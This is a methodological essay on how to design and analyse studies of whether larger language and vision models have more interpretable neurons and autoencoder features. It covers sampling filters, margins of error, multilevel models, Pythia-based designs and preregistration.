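Comparing only features that have a counterpart in the other model would leave out even more. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compared two autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-8B. The first was standard, and the second responded mainly to the direction of the activation vector and much less to its length, which is the "size" in the title. They tested how accurately the best single feature could identify a known concept, such as the language of a text. The second autoencoder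 was 14.9 percentage points more accurate, but the gap fell to 2.0 points when they kept only the 8,661 features that had a close match in the other autoencoder. Most of the advantage therefore came from features that the standard autoencoder lacked. A comparison of matched features in a small and a large model could likewise miss most of what the large model added.

### Exclusions that depend on the model

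Even a random sample of units usually comes from a filtered list. In their 2024 survey of 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues left out constant units, whose activation is practically the same for every ImageNet training image. 256 models had no constant units, but constant units made up more than 1% of the units in 89 models and more than 5% in 22. No explanation can help anyone predict a constant unit, so each one would score 0.5 if included. If 5% of a model's units are constant and the others average 0.90, the average over all units is 0.88, a drop equal to almost a fifth of the range across the 835 models.

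Dead SAE features raise the same issue. They hardly affect the comparison by Colin and colleagues, since 1.0% of ViT-S's features were dead and none of ViT-B's. But Naihin and Stambler also trained dictionaries without the usual training term that revives dead features. The standard dictionary then had 3,529 live features, and a version of the new one had 16,332. A judge rated similar shares of these live features interpretable (82% and 80%), but that comes to about 2,900 interpretable features in the standard dictionary and about 13,100 in the new one.

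Researchers sometimes also exclude very active features. Colin and colleagues left out features active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model. The average feature fired half as often in ViT-B, the larger model, as in ViT-S, so the limit was twenty times the average firing rate in ViT-B but ten times the average in ViT-S. If a feature fired on 12% of patches in ViT-S and its counterpart fired on 6% in ViT-B, the rule would remove only the ViT-S feature.

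Filters against rare features can have a larger effect. To get about 250 active features from each model, Van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 candidates for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for Apertus-8B, whose features fired less often. Requiring ten activating passages per feature cut the number of Apertus features by 51%.

If exactly 250 candidates passed in each model and 60% of those were interpretable, the two models would have the same score on the tested features. The interpretable share of all candidates would be between 50% and 67% for Pythia, but could be anywhere from 7.5% to 95% for Apertus. The low end of each range assumes that none of the untested candidates are interpretable, and the high end assumes that all of them are. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the whole Apertus dictionary from its score.

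Readers can easily overlook a filter when a study describes its sample as random. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, scores 100 randomly chosen features per method, but draws them only from features that pass filters for activation and number of contexts, so its averages describe that filtered group.

### What 84 units per model can show

Zimmermann and colleagues used a power analysis to decide how many units to test in their 2023 experiment. They first ran a pilot on GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, with themselves and other lab members as participants. The two models differed by 10 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 15 points. They set 10 points as the smallest difference of practical relevance, and needed 86 units per model to have a 95% chance of detecting it at a 1% significance level. They chose 84 so that 63 participants could each complete 40 trials, giving 30 responses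 per unit.

The experiment was therefore well designed to find large differences. For smaller ones, the relevant figure is the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models:

1.96 × 0.15 × √(2/84) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

Participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points in favor of ViT-B/32 to 7.5 points in favor of ResNet-50. Comparing all nine models with each other also means testing 36 pairs, which requires a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. With a simple correction for 36 tests, a difference would have to reach about 7.4 points to be significant.

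The later survey suggests that most real differences are smaller than this. Its 835 models spanned only 11 points on the machine score, so a 4-point difference would cover more than a third of that range, and the 2023 experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size. The survey scored every non-constant unit in the layers it covered, so its averages have no error from sampling units, although the automated judge can still be wrong.

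The finding of no practically relevant difference therefore holds for the team's own 10-point standard. It doesn't show that size has no effect.

Sample sizes vary widely in more recent work. *C²R* (2026) scored 128 features per autoencoder, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scored 1,000. The table gives the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models for these sample sizes. The second column assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, and the third assumes that each unit either passes or fails, with about half passing.

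| Units per model | Margin for graded scores | Margin for pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 4.5 points | 15 points |
| 128 | 3.7 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 4.4 points |

These margins reflect only how much the result would change with other units, not with other models of the same sizes.

### More units or more careful tests?

With a limited budget, a researcher can test many units briefly or a few units thoroughly. Colin and colleagues examined this choice in a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, whose average score was 0.556. They repeatedly drew subsets of these neurons, and the standard deviation of the average between draws was 0.029 for 10 neurons, 0.014 for 30 and 0.006 for 60. When they kept all 80 neurons but used fewer responses for each, the standard deviation was 0.028 with three responses to one image and 0.008 with one response to each of ten images. They concluded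 that it is better to test more features.

The figure for 60 neurons is too optimistic for a whole model. Any 60 of the 80 neurons make up three quarters of the group that defines the right answer, and a sample of all 80 would match it exactly. When a researcher draws n neurons from 80 without picking any twice, the standard deviation of the average is

(σ/√n) × √((80 − n)/79),

where σ is the standard deviation between neurons. With σ = 0.098, this formula comes close to all three reported values. For a model with thousands of features, the second factor is almost 1.

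| Neurons tested | Reported | Formula for 80 neurons | Formula for thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

The uncertainty with 60 neurons is therefore about twice as large as the pilot suggests. These are standard deviations, so the 95% margin would be about 0.025 for one model and 0.035 for the difference between two models.

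The team's advice to test more features still holds. The pilot's settings suggest that the full data had three responses to each of ten images, or 30 per neuron. If so, testing 30 neurons fully took 900 responses, and testing all 80 with one response per image took 800. The second design varied less, by 0.008 compared with 0.014, even though it used fewer responses. For a model with thousands of features, the variation would be roughly 0.014 for the second design and 0.018 for the first, so the second would still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

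A general formula explains why. With n units and r responses for each, the variance of a model's average is approximately

(variance between units)/n + (variance between responses)/(n × r).

The second term depends only on the total number of responses. If that total is fixed, the only way to reduce the variance is to spread the responses over more units.

To apply the formula to the 2023 experiment, I assume that the 15-point standard deviation includes the noise from 30 responses per unit, and that the average score is 80%. Collecting unlimited responses on the same 84 units would reduce the margin on a difference only from 4.5 points to 4.0. Spreading the same 2,520 responses per model over 840 units, three per unit, would reduce it to 2.4.

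Three responses are too few to judge a single unit, because a clear unit can score badly by chance. A researcher who wants to know whether a larger model has more unclear units, and not just a lower average score, needs more responses per unit.

### A pattern that disappeared

Small samples are especially risky when a researcher divides them into groups. In a pilot with 200 features, Naihin and Stambler found signs that rarely firing features were more often interpretable in their new autoencoder than in the standard one. They then tested 1,000 features per autoencoder. Among rarely firing features, 22.3% were interpretable in the standard autoencoder, compared with 24.3% and 23.5% in two versions of the new one. They attributed the earlier pattern to small-sample noise and made no claim about it.

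The pilot was probably too small to settle the matter. Even if it had 200 features per dictionary, split evenly into low, medium and high firing rates, each group had only about 67. With about 23% of features interpretable, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two dictionaries within a group is 14 percentage points. A study of model size would have the same problem if it tested 200 units per model and reported that only the rare ones become clearer with size. With 1,000 features per dictionary, the margin within each group is still about 6 points, so a modest difference among rare features remains possible.

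## What study design would make a size trend credible?

An auditor inspecting a large model needs to know how much of it people can understand, whatever makes its units hard to read. The relevant quantity is the *total effect* of size on interpretability, including any difficulty that arises because the units respond to rarer things. A theorist who wants to know whether extra neurons relieve crowding has to compare units that do similar jobs, and so needs an *adjusted effect*, which holds some consequences of size fixed.

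These effects can point in opposite directions. Suppose 80% of a small model's units respond to common things and score 0.80, while the other 20% respond to rare things and score 0.60, for an average of 0.76. In a large model, only 40% of units respond to common things and score 0.82, while 60% respond to rare things and score 0.62, for an average of 0.70. The total effect is a fall of 0.06, so the auditor has a harder job with the large model. But units of each kind score 0.02 higher, so the theorist is right that comparable units improved.

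### From size to score

Model size can change an interpretability score in four ways. A larger model can represent rarer things, usually has more layers, learns more from the same text, and may store more or fewer features per neuron. All four are part of the total effect of size on the score. A theorist is mainly interested in the last and tries to control for the others by comparing units with similar firing rates, at matching depths, in models that predict text equally well.

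The auditor and the theorist both need to separate the effect of model size from other effects of a developer's budget. A developer with more money often trains a larger model on more text, so size and training length increase together. The auditor and the theorist also need to remove differences caused only by the test, such as a correlation that falls because a unit fires rarely.

The adjusted effect is harder to interpret. A unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens might reliably detect a rare subject, or it might detect a common subject only occasionally. Units matched on firing rate may therefore have quite different functions, so matching doesn't guarantee the comparison the theorist wants.

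A researcher can estimate both effects from one sample by drawing units separately from bands of depth and firing rate. Let s be the average score in a band and w the band's weight. Then

total effect = Σ(w_large · s_large) − Σ(w_small · s_small), and

adjusted effect = Σ w · (s_large − s_small).

The total effect weights each band by the share of that model's units in it, while the adjusted effect uses the same band weights for both models. The adjusted comparison can't cover a band that is empty in the small model.

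### How many models?

In a size trend, each model is one data point, however many units a researcher tests in it. Colin and colleagues tested thousands of features in six vision transformers, but had only six data points for any comparison between models. One comparison, between the plausibility of participants' descriptions and how well each model divides a scene into objects, gave a rank correlation of −0.77 with p = 0.072. That comparison didn't involve model size, but a size trend across six models would also have only six data points.

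There are 720 ways to rank six models, and 74 of them give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.10. The reported 0.072 matches a common approximation that is less accurate for so few models. With six models, the rank correlation must be at least 0.89 for p to fall below 0.05.

With three model sizes, interpretability would consistently rise or fall with size by chance one time in three. With four sizes the chance is 8%, and with five it is under 2%. A study therefore needs at least five sizes for a perfectly consistent trend to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and six to eight leave room for a few models to be out of order.

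### What Pythia offers

The Pythia models come closest to what this study needs. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained them in eight sizes on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. The last column of the table includes repeat runs that another team added later.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Width | Runs on this data |
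|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 10 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 10 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 1.2B | 24 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 32 | 2,560 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 6.4B | 32 | 4,096 | 1 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 1 |

The number of layers doesn't rise steadily with model size, which complicates a smooth trend but helps to separate depth from width. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the 1.4B model is twice as wide. The 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide, but the 1.4B model has eight more layers. If scores change within the first pair but not the second, width is the more likely cause.

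The recipe varies with model size, with the learning rate falling from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. This is reasonable, because a learning rate that suits a small model can be wrong for a large one, and a badly trained large model would confound the comparison. A shared recipe should mean a shared rule for choosing settings, even if the rule gives different values at different sizes.

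Biderman and colleagues also trained all eight sizes on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. A researcher can check whether the trend repeats in these models, but they can't replace repeat runs on the original text because their training data differ.

### Repeat runs

A trend across single training runs could come from luck in one or two of them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of luck with nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new random seed changes both the initial weights and the way the text is packed into batches, so the runs can't show which matters more. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in loss and unusual accuracy. The suite has no repeat runs above 410 million parameters, so more than half of the models in the table have only one run.

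One way around this gap is to measure the variation between runs in the small models and assume that it is no greater in the large ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives this assumption some support, reporting that the disagreement between the predictions of separately trained copies falls slowly with size, in proportion to N^(−0.08) to N^(−0.20), where N is the number of parameters. At that rate, copies of the 12B model would disagree 48% to 75% as much as copies of the 410M model. But disagreement about the next token is not the same as variation in interpretability scores, so a few repeat runs at larger sizes would still be useful.

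Extra training runs take a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports 23,000 GPU-hours for 20 extra runs of a one-billion-parameter model, or about 1,150 GPU-hours to train each on roughly 100 billion tokens. If compute rises in proportion to parameters and tokens, two more runs at each of Pythia's five larger sizes would take about 170,000 GPU-hours. The 6.9B and 12B models account for nearly four fifths of that. Adding two runs each at only 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B would take about 36,000.

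Training one model part of the way and then finishing it several times, with the remaining text in different orders, takes less compute than independent runs but would probably give error bars that are much too narrow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports that copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent runs would have.

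### Equal tokens and equal loss

The final checkpoints are the right comparison for the auditor because all the Pythia models have seen the same amount of text by then. But van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped late in training in all their models except the 410M ones, and dropped most in the smallest. If interpretability also changes during this decline, part of the size trend will come from small models that have trained too long for their size. Repeating the analysis without the 70M and 160M models would show whether this happens.

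For the theorist, the researcher also compares checkpoints with equal loss. It is safer to match each model only to the next size down, so that both checkpoints are fairly late in training. If every larger model is matched to the final loss of the smallest, the 12B checkpoint will come from early in training, when its learning rate is still high, while the small model's has already fallen to its final level. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) fitted loss curves only to finished runs because unfinished ones would need extra terms for the learning rate.

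### Units, explanations and baselines

In each run, the researcher draws 480 neurons, 40 from each combination of four depth bands and three firing-rate bands. The depth bands are the first layer, the last layer, and the earlier and later halves of the layers in between. The firing-rate bands have the same limits in every model, for example below 0.1% of tokens, 0.1–1%, and above 1%. Neurons make a better main unit than SAE features because the architecture fixes their number. SAE features from dictionaries of two widths can serve as a check.

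A weak and a strong explainer each describe every sampled neuron in every model. A judge then uses each description to rate how likely each of 20 passages is to activate the neuron, which half of them do. The description's score is the AUROC of these ratings. Half of the non-activating passages should resemble the activating ones in subject, so that vague descriptions don't score too well.

Van der Ben and colleagues found this detection task the most stable of the four they tested, but still unreliable for single features. They attributed 0.18 of the variation in scores for Pythia-160M, and 0.07 for Apertus-8B, to lasting differences between features rather than the draw of passages, and they regard any share below 0.5 as poor. An average over 480 neurons can still be steady, but a list of the clearest neurons can't be trusted. The researcher should use at least three draws and the same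 random seeds for every model, since a lucky draw can raise all the models' scores together.

Every neuron also gets a *shuffled explanation*, one written for another neuron in the same run and the same bands. If shuffled explanations score 0.55 in a small model and 0.62 in a large one, a 0.07 rise in the scores for the neurons' own explanations is no evidence that the large model's neurons are more interpretable.

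The other baseline is a randomly initialized version of each model. Pythia's checkpoints include the weights before training, so this version is already available. The baseline matters most for the larger models, where Heap and colleagues found that random networks came closer to matching trained ones. A second random version is also useful, with new weights drawn to match the magnitude of the trained model's weights.

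### A model of the scores

A *multilevel model* suits these data because neurons belong to runs and runs belong to sizes. For one neuron, explainer and judge, the score is

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂W + β₃xW + s + r + u + j + e.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The expected score at one billion parameters with the strong explainer |
| β₁x | x is the base-2 logarithm of size in billions of parameters, so β₁ is the change in score for each doubling with the strong explainer |
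| β₂W | W is 1 for the weak explainer and 0 for the strong one, so β₂ is the difference between them at one billion parameters |
| β₃xW | How much the change per doubling differs with the weak explainer |
| s | How far one size departs from the straight line, in all its runs |
| r | How far one trained model departs from others of its size |
| u | How much clearer or murkier one neuron is than others in its model |
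| j | How high or low one judge tends to score |
| e | Everything else, including the passages drawn |

s, r, u and j are *random effects*. The analysis treats each as a draw from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width. It can separate s from r only if some sizes have several runs, which is one reason to include the repeat runs at the three smallest sizes.

Suppose β₁ is 0.5 points and β₃ is −0.8. Scores then rise by 0.5 points per doubling with the strong explainer and fall by 0.3 with the weak one. A researcher who used only the weak explainer would report that larger models are harder to understand.

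To estimate the adjusted effect, the researcher adds terms for the depth and firing-rate bands. To estimate the total effect, they omit these terms and weight each neuron by the number of neurons it represents. Two or three AI judges are too few to show how judges vary in general, so each should have its own fixed term, and the conclusion applies only to those judges. A judge might also favor large models, so the regression also needs a judge-by-size term like the one for explainers. If people's answers are scored as right or wrong, the same terms predict the log-odds of a right answer. Ratings on an ordered scale need an ordinal version of the regression, such as the one Madsen and colleagues used in their human study.

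Leaving out s and r would make the result look far more certain than it is. Suppose s and r each have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, or about 2 points combined, and that neuron scores within a model have a standard deviation of 15 points. No interpretability study supplies the figures for s and r, but Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models could vary between repeat runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The table gives the 95% margin of error on the total change in score from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. The last row assumes eight more sizes spread over the same range.

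| Sizes | Runs per size | Neurons per run | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 480 | 5.7 points |
| 8 | 1 | 4,800 | 5.4 points |
| 8 | 3 | 480 | 4.5 points |
| 16 | 1 | 480 | 3.5 points |

Testing ten times as many neurons hardly helps. Training one model at each of sixteen sizes works better than training three at each of eight, despite taking 16 runs instead of 24, because repeat runs can't average away a peculiarity that all models of one size share. Treating the 3,840 neurons in the first row as independent would make the margin appear to be 1.5 points. A true change equal to the correct margin would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

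### Fixing the analysis in advance

Such a study involves so many choices that a researcher could find a trend in either direction by trying enough of them. Before anyone scores a neuron, the plan should therefore name the target quantity, the main score and the smallest change that matters, say five points over the whole range. It should also say which neurons and runs to exclude. It could exclude runs with a jump in loss, like the two at 410M, but should never exclude a run because its interpretability score looks odd.

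A forecast is harder to adjust afterwards than a plan. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in the Delphi family, reports an example. The team fitted a curve to small models and recorded a prediction for the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the small models used 300 times less computing power. An interpretability study could fit its trend to the Pythia models up to 2.8B, record predictions for the 6.9B and 12B models, and only then score those two.

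When several analysis choices are reasonable, the study should report the results for every combination of them. For example, three thresholds for counting a neuron as active, two baseline corrections, two judges, two text collections and two measures of size give 48 analyses. If the trend is positive in 46 of them, it doesn't depend on one convenient choice. The 46 results aren't independent confirmations, though, because they all use the same models.

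The size of the trend also depends on how model size is measured. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which make up most of the smallest Pythia model. By that count, the largest Pythia model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, or 9.2 doublings. By the parameter counts in the models' names, it is 171 times the size, or 7.4 doublings. A ten-point rise in interpretability from the smallest model to the largest would therefore be 1.1 points per doubling without embeddings, but 1.3 using the named sizes.

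The total and adjusted effects are answers to different questions, so they don't belong in the same set of 48. Mixing them could make a sound result look fragile. To help readers compare studies, van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist of what researchers should report: the text collection, how they chose the passages, the number of draws, the exact explainer and at least one measure of stability.

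### Testing explanations by intervention

To test explanations of what neurons do, the researcher can sample neurons from each run and switch them off one at a time. For each neuron, a judge reads two passages and an explanation of the neuron's effect on the output, then predicts in which passage switching it off will change the model's next-word predictions more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The shuffled explanations provide the baseline here too.

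Scoring by the size of the change would be misleading. A large model has more neurons, so each neuron may contribute less to the output. Its effects would then look weaker even if people could predict them perfectly. Asking people to choose between two passages from the same model avoids this problem, if the difference between the passages is large enough to measure reliably.

Van der Ben and colleagues regard interventions and explanation scores as complementary, since explanation scores can cover millions of features and interventions show effects on the model's behavior. If both scores rise with model size, the trend applies to neurons' effects on behavior as well as to what activates them. If only explanation scores rise, what activates a neuron is easier to identify in larger models, but the neurons are no easier to use for changing the model's behavior.

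### Which results would count for or against a trend

| Result | Bearing on the claimed trend |
|---|---|
| The trend has the same sign with both explainers, remains after correction for both baselines, and predicts the scores of the 6.9B and 12B models | Strong support |
| There is a trend overall but none within bands of depth and firing rate | Supports a total effect and counts against an adjusted one |
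| There is a trend within bands but none overall | Supports an adjusted effect that a changing mix of neurons cancels out |
| Only the weak explainer shows a trend | Refutes the claim that the neurons themselves changed |
| The randomly initialized twins show the same trend | Weakens it, because learning isn't needed to produce it |
| There is a trend at equal tokens but none at equal loss | Leaves the total effect standing but suggests that it works through better prediction |
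| The trend disappears without one size or one run | Weakens it |
| The 95% interval includes both zero and changes of more than five points | Settles nothing |
| The whole 95% interval lies within five points of zero | Refutes any trend large enough to matter |

The last result would be hard to get. With three runs at each of eight sizes, the margin of error is 4.5 points, so the estimate would have to fall within half a point of zero. Showing that size makes no difference requires more sizes than detecting a large effect.

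### The number of judgments

The full design has eight sizes, three runs of each, and three versions of every run: the final checkpoint, the equal-loss checkpoint and the random twin. That makes 72 networks and 34,560 neurons. Every neuron needs 24 tests of 20 passages, because there are two explainers, two judges, three draws of passages, and both a real and a shuffled explanation. That comes to about 830,000 tests, or 16.6 million judgments of single passages, so AI judges would have to make nearly all of them.

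People can check a smaller sample by choosing between two passages for each neuron. Collecting three responses for each of 120 neurons in each of the 24 trained models takes 8,640 responses, and adding shuffled explanations for a quarter of the neurons takes another 2,160. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 participants $2.95 each and got 13,400 usable responses, or roughly ten cents per response. At that rate the human test would cost about $1,050 before platform fees, but several times that amount is more realistic because reading passages takes longer than clicking on a picture.

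A small team could use the existing Pythia runs instead of training new models, with one run at each of the five larger sizes and three at each of the three smaller ones. It would compare only final checkpoints and random twins. With 120 neurons per network, both explainers, one judge, two draws, and real and shuffled explanations, the team would need about 540,000 passage judgments, a thirtieth of the full design's number. A human check of 40 neurons from one model of each size, with three responses per neuron, would take 960 responses and cost about $100 at the same rate.

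Under the earlier assumptions, the margin of error is about 5.7 points for this reduced design, compared with 4.5 for the full one. The reduced design could detect a large trend but not rule out a modest one. The team should keep all eight sizes, even if that means fewer neurons in each, because dropping sizes would reduce precision the most. The team should also keep the weak explainer and both baselines, because without them it couldn't distinguish most rows of the table of results.

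### Would another family show the same trend?

Even a clear trend in Pythia might not hold in other model families. Pythia's training recipe dates from 2023, and its neurons lack the gates that most recent language models have. Adding other public models wouldn't make the sample representative. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that research and commercial interests determine which models exist, and that nobody chose them to cover the range of possible models.

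That is a reason to repeat the study within each of several families. Pooling single models from many families would bring back the confounds that a shared recipe removes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) offers some precedent. It used repeat runs from both the Pythia and GPT-2 families to test a pattern in how language models' behavior develops, and found the pattern in different architectures.

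Three other families could test a trend found in Pythia, each in a different way:

- DataDecide has 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on each of 25 text collections. It could show whether the trend depends on the data. But every model gets 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trains on 250 times as much text as the smallest, and below one billion parameters the repeat runs stop after a quarter of the target computing budget.
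- OLMo 2 has saved checkpoints at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used alongside Pythia. Three sizes can't establish a trend, but if Pythia had already predicted its direction, all three would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in six.
- Delphi has gated neurons and reaches 25 billion parameters. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs, including three seeds at each of the two computing budgets below the largest. Its models differ in training length as well as size. One has 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion training tokens, while the largest trained on 600 billion. The analysis would need separate terms for parameters and tokens.

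The researcher should estimate a separate slope for each family before averaging them. Three or four families are too few to show much about how slopes vary among families in general. If scores rose with size in Pythia and fell in Delphi, an average near zero would describe neither family. The next step would then be to train matched models that differ only in whether their neurons have gates.
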